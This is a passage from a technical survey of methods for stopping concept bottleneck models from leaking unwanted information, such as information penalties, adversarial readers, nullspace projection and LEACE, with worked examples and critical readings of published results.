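One of their datasets, MPI3D, shows objects on a robot arm, with properties such as colour, size and camera height varying independently. The penalty reduced URR there from 28.1% to 0.0%, but it also reduced task accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9%, about the level of models that predict from hard concepts. The concepts in this test left most of the answer undetermined, so the model without the penalty must have relied on other information for most of its accuracy. The match with hard models is also useful evidence because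 it does not depend on how good the probes were. If the layer still held much information about the answer, the task head had not learned to use it.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, URR fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues used a much weaker penalty there, trying γ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, compared with 1, 3 and 5 on MPI3D. If their code scales the loss terms as the formula does, only the CIFAR-10 values were below the threshold of 1, so leaking information about the answer could still reduce the loss on the photographs.

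A stronger penalty might not have removed all the surplus information, because the output that minimises squared error still depends on how clear the image is. If p(x) is the probability that a concept is present given the image, the output with the lowest average squared error is 3 × (2p(x) − 1). This is 2.94 for a clear image with p(x) = 0.99 and 1.2 for a blurred one with p(x) = 0.7, whatever the value of γ. Such ambiguity should be rarer on MPI3D, where the camera records a controlled scene.

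These results support the penalty when the concepts are plainly visible and γ is large, but on ordinary photographs it has so far had almost no effect.

### Penalising everything in the layer

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* applies the original bottleneck to the concept layer. The paper writes C for that layer's outputs, but they are called Z here, as before, and Z₀ is the earlier layer from which the network computes them. The goal is to maximise

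I(Z₀;Z) + I(Z;Y) − β · I(X;Z)

The last term, the penalty, counts all the information about the input, including what the concepts require. The researchers place it on the concept layer. Compressing Z₀ would also limit Z, since Z cannot contain more about the input than Z₀ does, but they wanted direct control over the layer that people read.

The concept layer again contains noise, but the network learns how much to add. For each concept, one small module outputs a mean and another a standard deviation, and the network draws a logit from that normal distribution. The researchers tried two ways of turning the goal into a loss.

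The estimator variant adds an estimate of I(X;Z) to the usual task and concept losses. For each value the network draws, it takes the log of the ratio between the value's density given the actual input and its average density given randomly chosen training inputs. A value that is equally likely for any input therefore contributes nothing. If the density is 0.4 for the actual input and averages 0.1 for the others, the value contributes log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39 nats.

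The bounded variant avoids the estimate by using an inequality. Because the network computes Z from Z₀, I(X;Z) is at most I(Z₀;Z). Substituting the larger quantity turns the goal into

(1 − β) · I(Z₀;Z) + I(Z;Y)

The penalty is now part of the first term. As long as β is below 1, this goal never rewards the network for carrying less information, and a larger β only weakens the incentive to predict the concepts. In practice, another part of the loss can limit the information by rewarding entropy in the concept layer. The researchers calculate that entropy from the learned standard deviations, so the reward favours more noise.

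With this reward, the bounded variant at first identified the species correctly only 60.8% of the time on CUB. The researchers suspected that gradients from the entropy term were damaging the part of the network that processes the image. Blocking those gradients raised accuracy to 72.6%, and the main results use this version. In those results, the entropy term therefore acts only on the small modules near the concept layer and does not train the rest of the encoder to discard information.

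### Reported accuracy and leakage

The researchers added both variants to several existing models on CUB. These included hard and soft CBMs, the autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues, ProbCBM (which predicts a distribution for each concept), and IntCEM (a concept embedding model trained to respond well to interventions).

Their main leakage measure is the oracle impurity score, whose validity is disputed. It compares how well each unit predicts every concept with how well the true concept labels predict one another. A score of 0 means no difference. The score can detect a "wing colour" unit that also encodes beak shape, but it does not test for nuisance variables outside the concept set.

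| Model on CUB | Species right: original | Bounded | Estimator | Impurity: original | Bounded | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 4.31 | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 3.77 | 3.58 | 3.69 |
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 4.69 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Soft, independent | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.6% | – | – | – |
| ProbCBM | 71.8% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 4.30 | 2.43 | 2.57 |
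| IntCEM | 75.9% | 77.8% | 77.3% | 8.74 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% | 77.7% | 77.4% | 3.90 | 2.84 | 2.72 |

Every model became more accurate, and concept accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the original 95% to 96%. Impurity fell most in the soft joint model, where the task directly shapes the concept values, and hardly changed in the hard independent model, where the task does not affect them.

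The smallest accuracy gains are uncertain. In a second table in the paper, which repeats the comparison for the hard joint model, the estimator variant scores 64.7%, below the original 65.0%. The rows for hard models are also difficult to interpret because, according to an appendix, all the models in the experiments pass non-binary concept values to the head.

Results were mixed on AwA2, a dataset of 50 animal species, where the bounded variant was less accurate than the original for four of the seven models and the estimator variant for three. On aPY, which covers 32 varied classes, the soft joint model improved from 79.7% to 85.0% with the bounded variant and 86.0% with the estimator. Several penalised models beat the "black-box" network trained without concepts (86.6%), but so did the original IntCEM and autoregressive models, so the black-box accuracy was not an upper limit.

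The leakage results are less uniform than the paper's summary, in which the researchers claim that the penalties reduce leakage in every scenario. When they randomly removed half of the CUB concepts, impurity in the hard independent model rose from 12.31 to about 12.6, well within the variation between runs. The figures for other datasets add little support. For the original ProbCBM and autoregressive models, the AwA2 scores and standard deviations are identical to those for CUB, which would be very unlikely if they had been measured separately on different images.

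Incomplete concept sets remained a problem even with the penalty. The researchers removed the half of the CUB concepts that revealed most about the species, which makes leaked information most useful for predicting it. Impurity in the soft joint model rose to 16.29 without a penalty. With either variant of the penalty, it rose to about 13.2, more than six times its value with the complete set.

In a more practical test, the researchers corrected the soft joint model's concepts group by group and averaged its accuracy over the whole sequence. On CUB, the average rose from 54.4% without a penalty to 65.6% with the bounded variant and 64.6% with the estimator. The original model's accuracy dipped partway through the sequence, while the penalised models' accuracy climbed steadily. When the researchers replaced 64 of the 112 concepts with noise, the penalised models scored slightly lower than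 the original (30.5% and 29.3%, against 32.1%). The researchers regard this sensitivity to the quality of the concepts as useful, since it could help a designer tell a good set from a bad one.

### Did the penalty cause the gains?

Several of the paper's findings make it hard to attribute the improvement to the compression. The researchers varied β, the strength of the penalty, from 0.1 to 0.9 and found almost no difference. The soft joint model's accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%, compared with 70.8% for the original. The researchers called the comparison inconclusive and chose 0.5. A ninefold change in β should have some visible effect if the penalty is responsible for the improvement. All the penalised models also had the modules that add noise, and the comparison did not include a run with those modules and β set to zero, so the noise alone might explain part of the gain.

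When information was measured directly, the penalty reduced I(X;Z) in IntCEM, as intended, but surprisingly increased it in the soft joint CBM, the model whose impurity fell the most. The researchers argue that the original model compressed too much and lost useful features, while the penalised one kept what mattered for the answer and dropped the noise. That is possible, but a drop in total information then cannot be the reason this model became cleaner. Their account also treats extra information as harmless when it helps with the answer, whereas under the definition I(Z;X|C) it is still leakage.

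The paper also supports the penalty with a theorem, which gives a tighter guarantee on errors for new data when β is small enough. For the 4,796 training images of CUB and a confidence of 95%, the proof requires β to be below about 0.002, even under the most favourable assumption about the network. The experiments used a β of 0.5, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### What each penalty charges for

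Since the network computes Z from the input alone, the total information splits into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z|C)

C again stands for the true concepts. The first part is the information the code is supposed to carry, and the second is leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* penalises both parts, while Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the leakage. In the AND example, a flawless unit carries 1 bit, which the total penalty counts and the Minimal CBM penalty does not. If the unit also reveals n, it carries 2 bits, and both penalties count the extra one.

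The Minimal CBM penalty also covers the format of the code, which the total penalty largely ignores. A unit that outputs exactly +5 and −5 carries no surplus information, but it incurs a penalty of 2 nats because each output is 2 away from its target.

Information can also appear in the wrong unit. Suppose a model has one unit for tumour grade and another for tumour stage, and the grade unit starts to reveal stage as well. The layer's total information hardly changes, because the layer already contained the stage. But the grade unit's target depends only on grade, so any variation with stage moves the unit off target.

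The difference matters most when a designer tries to remove a leak that helps with the answer. In the AND example, revealing n whenever c is 1 would reduce the task loss by 0.35 nats but add only 0.17 nats to the total penalty at β = 0.5. The network therefore does better by leaking, which may be part of why this method did not lose accuracy. Removing the leak would take a β of at least 1. But at that strength, encoding a concept unrelated to the answer increases the penalty by as much as it reduces the concept loss, so the network gains nothing from encoding it. The designer would have to give the concept loss more weight to protect the code. A Minimal CBM avoids this conflict when the concepts are clearly visible in the input. A unit on its target incurs no penalty, so the designer can raise γ as far as necessary without putting the concept at risk.

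## The view that the network should be trained against a reader

An information penalty needs a formula for how much information the layer carries. Adversarial training instead trains the encoder to prevent a second network, the reader, from predicting a nuisance variable, such as a patient's sex, from the representation. The designer must choose the nuisance variable and label it for the training examples, but does not have to add noise to the layer or pick a reference distribution. The reasoning is that if nothing can predict a patient's sex from the representation, the answer computed from it cannot depend on sex. However, the encoder is tested only against the readers included in training, and usually there is just one.

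### The loss and one training step

The encoder minimises

L = L_task + β · L_code − α · L_reader

L_task and L_code are the answer loss and the concept loss of an ordinary CBM. L_reader is the reader's average cross-entropy when it predicts the nuisance, and α > 0 is its weight. Because of the minus sign, the encoder lowers its own loss by raising the reader's. The reader minimises L_reader, and the task head minimises L_task.

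Suppose a layer should encode whether an X-ray shows a bone spur without revealing the patient's sex (n = 1 for female, 0 for male). The reader multiplies one unit's value z by a weight w and applies a sigmoid to get the probability that the patient is female. In one training step the patient is female, z is 0.4 and w is 2, so the reader outputs 0.69. Raising either w or z would improve this prediction. Training therefore raises w to improve the reader and lowers z to make the prediction worse. If the X-ray shows a bone spur, L_code pushes z back up.

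With a perfect reader, the third term would be an information penalty. The lowest cross-entropy a reader can reach is H(N|Z) = H(N) − I(Z;N). Since H(N) does not depend on the encoder, raising the perfect reader's loss is the same as lowering I(Z;N).

But I(Z;N) is the wrong quantity to penalize when the nuisance correlates with a concept, because even a flawless code then carries some information about the nuisance, and the encoder can remove it only by damaging the code. Giving the reader the true concepts as well as the representation solves this. A perfect reader's loss is then H(N|C,Z), so training penalizes the encoder only for I(Z;N|C), the information the representation carries about the nuisance beyond what the concepts already provide.

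A similar choice arises in research on fairness. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared matching a representation's distribution across demographic groups with matching it only among people who share a correct answer. On one dataset where rates of positive answers differed greatly between groups, the first requirement reduced the model's AUC from 0.90 to 0.71, and the second only to 0.89. They enforced both with normalizing flows rather than a reader, but the reason for conditioning on the correct answer is the same.

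### Gradient reversal and its alternatives

Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, trains all the parts in a single pass. The designer inserts a layer between the encoder and the reader that leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −α on the backward pass. In the X-ray example, the gradient of the reader's loss with respect to z is −0.62, so with α = 1 the encoder receives +0.62. Ordinary gradient descent then lowers z. No other part of the training code has to change.

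*Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) describes the other common method, which alternates between two steps. The first step fits the reader with the encoder fixed, and the second updates the encoder and the task head with the reader fixed. A designer can update the reader several times for each encoder update, which keeps L_reader closer to the minimum that the theory assumes.

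Both methods reward the encoder for making the reader wrong, but the goal is to make it uncertain. A reader that is always wrong about a yes-or-no property reveals as much as one that is always right, because anyone can reverse its answers. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) therefore treats accuracy below 50% as just as informative as accuracy above it.

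The maximum-entropy variant addresses this by training the encoder to make the reader's predicted probabilities equal. If the reader gives "female" a probability of 0.69, gradient reversal pushes that probability past 0.5 towards 0. The maximum-entropy loss is lowest at 0.5, so it doesn't push the probability any further.

### Why training is unstable

Ordinary training reduces a single loss, but in adversarial training each network's progress changes the problem the other has to solve. Near the intended solution, the reader's advantage over guessing is roughly proportional to w · d, where w is a parameter of the reader and d is the distance the encoder leaves between the two groups. The reader adjusts w to increase this product, and the encoder adjusts d to reduce it. If both take steps of size η at the same time, w² + d² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at each step, so the networks circle the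 solution, w = d = 0, and drift slowly away from it. Other parts of the loss may dampen this movement but aren't guaranteed to.

The gradient that reaches the encoder can also vanish, because it is proportional to the reader's error. A reader that gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 has an error of 0.001, so the encoder receives almost no signal when the leak is most obvious. Klochkov and colleagues list vanishing and unstable gradients among the known problems of adversarial classifiers.

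A larger α strengthens the signal but can keep the network from learning its task. When Elazar and Goldberg raised α to 5, their sentiment classifier stayed at 50%, which is chance. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training proved "highly unstable and impractical" in early experiments.

### What a failed reader proves

Even when training is stable, a failed reader proves little. Let q(n|c,z) be the probability that the reader gives to the nuisance. Its loss has two parts:

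L_reader = H(N|C,Z) + E[KL(p(n|c,z) || q(n|c,z))]

The first part is the uncertainty that really remains. The second measures how far the reader falls short of the best possible prediction. It is never negative, so

H(N|C) − L_reader ≤ I(Z;N|C)

The left side is the leakage that the reader detects, which is only a lower bound on the true leakage. The encoder can raise L_reader by removing information, which increases the first part, or by rearranging it into a form that this reader cannot decode, which increases the second, and the loss rewards both equally.

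In the AND example, the unit's outputs average 0.5 both when n is 1 (0.99 and 0.01) and when n is 0 (0.90 and 0.10). A logistic regression reader therefore does best with a weight of zero on the output, and it gives n = 1 a probability of 0.5 even if it also receives c. The lower bound is then 0 bits, although the true leakage is 1 bit. A weight of zero also sends no gradient to the encoder, so raising α would not remove the leak. A reader with a hidden layer could detect the leak, but the encoder could then learn a finer pattern that this reader misses.

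By contrast, the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues is an upper bound on leakage, so if it reaches zero, no reader can recover any surplus information from the noisy layer. A lower bound is useful for detecting a leak, because a reader that succeeds on new data is good evidence of one.

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) pointed out that, in practice, people who receive a supposedly fair representation may recover the protected attribute if their models are more powerful than those the designers used to remove it. This is a problem for the designers and for the auditors and regulators who have to certify such data.

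### What fresh probes recovered

Elazar and Goldberg showed that a stronger probe is unnecessary. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained a reader with one hidden layer to recover the writer's race, gender or age, and used gradient reversal to train the encoder against it. The data contained equal numbers of each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

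By the end of training, the readers' accuracy was close to 50%. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a new probe on the same data, with the same architecture as the reader.

| Task and nuisance | Fresh probe: ordinary training | Fresh probe: adversarial training | Task accuracy: ordinary | Task accuracy: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
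| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but very little for gender and age. One possible explanation was that the encoder overfitted, removing the information from its training examples but not from new ones. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training and testing fresh probes within the training data, where the probes still reached 58% to 64% accuracy. Rare words may be part of the explanation, because the tweets that probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which the encoder had fewer chances to adjust.

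The researchers also tried to strengthen the reader, but no configuration removed all the information. Larger readers helped in some settings and made things worse in others. Training against five readers at once reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten readers the network could not learn the task.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned part of this result in a follow-up study, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They tested the gender and age probes on new writers and on other collections of text. The probes reached about 53.5% on new writers from the original collection and mostly fell to around 50% on other collections, although the age probe reached 55.1% on blogs. Probes of the ordinary networks also transferred badly. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned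 accidental patterns in one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions elsewhere.

The criticism is fair for gender and age, but it does not show that adversarial training works. The study did not retest race, and Elazar and Goldberg's race probe had reached 59.7% on 166,000 unseen tweets. The failure of a tweet-trained probe on hotel reviews also gives only a lower bound on what a probe can recover, because one trained on hotel reviews might succeed. Barrett and colleagues treat their results as separate from the main finding that adversarial training can fail.

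### Why training can prefer the wrong encoder

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that adversarial training can favour an encoder that keeps the information the training is meant to remove, even in a simple setting where the method should work well.

They assume a frozen representation with separate features for the task and the nuisance. Each set can predict its own label perfectly. A new linear layer combines the features, and the task head and the reader on top of it are both linear. The head maximises its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples. Among those nearest examples, the nuisance features also predict the task label.

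This example uses four invented people. The task is to predict profession, given by the sign of the first feature. The nuisance variable is gender, given by the sign of the second. The new layer outputs one number. Its clean version uses only the profession feature, and its mixed version adds half of the gender feature and rescales the result.

| Profession feature | Gender feature | Clean output | Mixed output |
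|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.24 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.34 |
| −3 | 1 | −3 | −2.24 |

With either version of the output, a reader that predicts gender from the sign is right half the time, and the head predicts profession perfectly. But the head's margin is 1 with the clean output and 1.34 with the mixed one. This larger margin is a reason to prefer the mixed version, and the reader's accuracy gives no reason to prefer the clean one.

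Kumar and colleagues prove that such a mixed layer always exists under their assumptions. With further assumptions about how the labels and features correlate near the decision boundaries, it also has a lower combined loss than the clean layer, so training favors it. They also warn that removal methods can destroy useful task features, but they prove this for null-space projection, which deletes directions from the representation. For adversarial training, they prove only that the nuisance can survive.

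Real networks do not satisfy these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments with RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. They measured how much a classifier relied on the nuisance by testing it on examples that reversed the usual correlation between the nuisance and the answer. If a clean classifier gets 80% of these examples right and the tested classifier gets 60%, the tested classifier's score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25.

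In a task about contradictory sentences, where the nuisance was the presence of words such as "never", adversarial training lowered this score but left it well above zero. On two Twitter datasets it made no significant difference. When the researchers started from a classifier that did not use the nuisance, adversarial training eventually made the classifier use it. These experiments show whether the classifier uses the nuisance, which the fresh probes could not show because a probe can find information that the task head never uses.

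### What has followed

In one response, Klochkov and colleagues replaced the reader's loss in the encoder's objective with the squared length of the reader's weight vector, reasoning that a reader with nothing to use will have weights of zero. They also attached linear readers to several layers, because a nuisance may mix with useful features before the last layer. The method requires no nuisance labels for the main dataset, only a separate set of examples with and without the nuisance.

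The researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with background stripes whose angle indicated the digit, then tested them on digits without stripes. With a reader on the last hidden layer only, two simple networks got up to 98% of the test digits right, but a third, with much wider middle layers, got 84%. Adding a reader at its widest layer raised this to about 98%. In a larger network, the results depended heavily on which layers had readers, and the researchers recommend putting them on the layers just before the network narrows.

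This is good evidence that the networks stopped using the stripes, but it does not show that the layers no longer contained them. The researchers call the new penalty "purely heuristic", and it can miss the same kind of leak as the old one. In the AND example, the best linear reader already has a weight of zero, so the penalty would be zero while the unit leaks a full bit.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested removal with much stronger probes in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, running 110,000 automated searches for models that could recover sensitive information from supposedly fair representations. They concluded that methods have serious trouble removing this information if they are deterministic and do not round their values. That qualification supports the two rival views described earlier, since hard codes round their values and the information penalties add noise.

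In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues reported that every method they tried made demographic groups harder to identify, but none achieved exact invariance. Their X-ray experiments included adversarial training. Normalizing flows worked best, but probes could still identify a patient's sex from chest X-ray representations with an AUC of about 0.6, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the benefits others have reported from removing demographic information came from removing only part of it, which may simply discourage overfitting.

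### Protecting the code in a language model

Adversarial training is more promising as a way to make the head use the code. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They placed an unsupervised layer beside it because a few concepts such as "sports" or "business" cannot supply everything needed to write a sentence. A final linear layer combines the two to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word.

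The unsupervised layer may also encode the topic, and the final layer can then ignore the concept units. If it does, setting "sports" to a high value will not produce text about sports. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a linear reader to predict the named concepts from the unsupervised layer, and use the maximum-entropy loss to make its predictions uniform. They discard the reader after training.

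To measure steerability, the researchers set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Steerability: no reader | Steerability: with reader | Perplexity: no reader | Perplexity: with reader |
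|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

Steerability rose on every dataset, and most on the one with 14 concepts. The concept units' accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Sun and colleagues describe steerability without the reader as close to random. This is roughly true of SST2, but on AG News and DBpedia it was two to three times what an even split between concepts would give, so the concept units already had some influence.

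Perplexity also rose on every dataset. The increases on Yelp, AG News and DBpedia were small, but on SST2 perplexity nearly doubled and exceeded an ordinary fine-tuned model's 84.7. Sun and colleagues argue that small differences do not matter, because the perplexity of text that lacks fluency can quickly reach about 500. That is a reasonable defence of the small increases, but it is less convincing for SST2.

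The ablation shows that the reader made the code more influential, but not that the unsupervised layer contained no information about the concepts. The main results do not include a fresh probe of that layer. A linear reader is a sensible choice because the final layer is also linear, but this does not guarantee that the reader will detect every leak the final layer can use. In the AND example, a head with a single threshold could use the leak even though a logistic-regression reader did no better than chance.

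### Reducing gender bias in a concept bottleneck model

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, put the reader at the other end of the network, where it reads the model's answers. The task was to recognise 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling, in 20,792 photographs of people. GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored how well each concept fitted each photograph. A linear layer then predicted the activity from these scores.

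Most of the concepts had nothing to do with gender, but together their scores still revealed it. The researchers removed the concepts most closely associated with gender and retrained the model, but its bias did not fall. They suspect that the new model picked up gender from the remaining concepts. Many small scores can also combine to affect the answer. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction, and using only the 25 largest contributions changed the answer to "cooking".

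They therefore added a top-k filter, which keeps only the k highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero. They then trained the final layer against a reader that predicted gender from the model's output.

Bias amplification is the difference in accuracy between predicting gender from the model's answers and predicting it from the true activities. Random errors are first added to the true activities until they are as inaccurate as the model's answers. The difference therefore measures the extra information about gender in the model's answers.

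| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy with reader | Bias amplification with reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on CLIP features | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| CBM with sparse weights | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Tong and colleagues report a 28% reduction in bias, which matches the difference between the ordinary network (8.68%) and the filtered CBM with a reader (6.29%). The filtered CBM already had less bias than the ordinary network without the reader, with bias amplification of 7.84%. Adding the reader reduced this to 6.29%, or by about a fifth, and lowered accuracy by 0.66 percentage points.

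This reader receives only the answers, and training changes only the final layer. The concept scores therefore carry as much information about gender as before, but the final layer uses less of it.

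## The view that unwanted directions should be removed, or merely left unused

Adversarial training needs a second network because nobody knows in advance how the layer stores the nuisance. A simpler assumption is that a property such as the patient's sex shifts the representation along a straight line. A designer who finds that line can delete it from the representation, so that nobody can read the property there. The designer can instead leave the line in place and train the task head to ignore it.

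### Tying a property to a direction

A representation z of 384 numbers is a point in a space with 384 dimensions. A direction v is a vector of length 1 in that space, and the inner product z·v gives the point's position along v.

There are two common ways to find a property's direction. The difference of means is the average representation of examples with the property minus the average of those without it. A linear probe instead learns a weight for each unit, and these weights together form the direction.

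The difference of means and the best linear probe can give different directions. Let s be 1 for a female patient and −1 for a male one, and let b be 1 for a bright X-ray and −1 for a dark one, independently of s. Suppose a layer has two units with the values (s + b, b). The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along the first unit. The best linear probe has direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the brightness and leaves exactly s. The difference of means describes how the representation changes with s, while the probe describes how best to detect s. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, and it matters both for removing a direction and for leaving it unused.

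### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove a property one probe at a time. They train a linear probe and delete the component of every representation along the probe's direction w:

z′ = z − (z·w)w

The probe now gives the same output for every input. Other probes may still succeed, so the researchers train a new one on what remains, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe beats guessing the most common class.

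Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text, using the words most strongly associated with "he" and with "she". A linear probe's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered a linear probe's accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as "woman" minus "man". A small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time, which the researchers expected because their method is meant to stop only linear probes.

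The method can also delete too much. In the two-unit example, the first probe has the direction (1, −1), and deleting it leaves both units equal to b + s/2. The group averages still differ, so a second round deletes the direction (1, 1) and sets both units to zero. This also removes the brightness, which had nothing to do with the patient's sex.

Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen more generally. Each round shortens the representation as long as the new probe finds a new direction in which it varies, so enough rounds can destroy the whole representation. They also showed that a single round can make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose one coordinate encodes profession and another encodes gender, and the classifier uses only the sign of the first. Because the two properties are correlated in the training data, the gender probe learns a direction that mixes them, say (0.6, 0.8).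 Projecting out this direction moves the point (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24) and the point (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2). The classifier now gives different outputs for these two people, who differ only in gender.

Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted property and kept them frozen during removal. On the task about contradictory sentences, accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation they tested except zero. Stopping early did not reliably help. On a synthetic task, the classifier depended more on the unwanted property partway through removal than at the start.

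Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that deleting only the difference-of-means direction protected GloVe vectors against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### LEACE and its theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains why one step can be enough. It proves that no linear predictor of a property can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average representation. A loss is convex if its value at an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses, as is true of cross-entropy and squared error.

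The proof that equal averages are sufficient takes three steps:

1. Replace the predictions for all the examples in a class by their average. By convexity, the expected loss cannot rise.
2. The predictor is linear, so its average prediction for a class equals its prediction at the class's average representation.
3. All the classes have the same average representation, so the predictor now gives the same output for all of them. It has become a constant, and its loss is no higher than before.

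Conversely, if a constant is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the weights must be zero, which happens only when the class averages are equal.

The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the formula

z′ = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W whitens the data, transforming it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from the original representation.

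For a yes-or-no property, this simplifies to

z′ = z − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where d is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation. Σ⁻¹d is the direction of a linear probe fitted by least squares. LEACE therefore uses the probe's direction to measure how much to subtract, and subtracts it along the difference of means.

In the two-unit example, it computes s by subtracting the second unit from the first, then subtracts s from the first unit. The units change from (s + b, b) to (b, b), with an average squared change of 1. Setting the first unit to zero would also equalise the averages, but the average squared change would be 2 because this deletes the unit's brightness along with s.

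Any linear edit that equalises the averages must send the difference of means to zero, but such edits can differ in where they move each point. An orthogonal projection moves every point to the nearest point on a fixed plane. LEACE can use a different plane, calculated from the correlations between units to make the average squared change as small as possible. This holds however the designer weights the units when measuring the change.

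The smaller change matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about parts of speech from BERT, a language model. It deleted 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 and still left some linear information. They also applied LEACE to every layer of larger language models, from first to last, because editing one layer changes the next. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while an earlier method that ignores correlations between units raised it to 3.24.

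### Removing a nuisance without damaging the code

Equal averages across the whole dataset do not guarantee equal averages within each class of answers. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict people's professions. They measured bias by how much the classifier's success in recognising a profession differed between men and women. Removing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations.

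A likely reason is that gender can be unreadable in the whole dataset but still readable among nurses alone, as Ravfogel and colleagues had pointed out. In their fairness experiments, they trained each round's probe on people from one randomly chosen profession.

The problem is worse for a prescribed code. Suppose a unit is exactly 1 when a knee has a bone spur and −1 when it does not, and its value agrees with the patient's sex nine times in ten. The unit's average is then 0.8 for one sex and −0.8 for the other. LEACE, applied to this unit alone, would replace it with a constant and erase the concept, although the unit leaks nothing beyond the concept. By contrast, LEACE would not change the leaky unit in the AND example at all, because that unit's output averages 0.5 whether the nuisance n is 0 or 1.

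The remedy is to equalise the averages separately for each value of the concept. When c is 1, the leaky unit's value is 0.99 or 0.90 depending on n, a difference that a conditional method would detect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) imposes this kind of constraint within each group of examples with the same task label. It also examines SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. SPLINCE could protect a concept in a layer with spare directions, but a single unit has only one direction, which must be either kept or deleted.

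### Four points with equal averages

The property may be fully present even where the averages are equal. For example, let a and s each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the layer's two units be (a, a·s).

| a | s | First unit | Second unit | Product of the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

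The two points with s = 1 average to (0, 0), and so do the two with s = −1. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy therefore learns to give both values a probability of 0.5, and LEACE leaves the representation unchanged. But the layer still carries the full bit of information about s, because the product of its units is a²·s = s.

An ordinary task head with one hidden ReLU layer could read s and use it. ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. If z₁ and z₂ are the values of the two units, the sum ReLU(z₁ + z₂) + ReLU(−z₁ − z₂) is 2 when s is 1 and 0 when s is −1.

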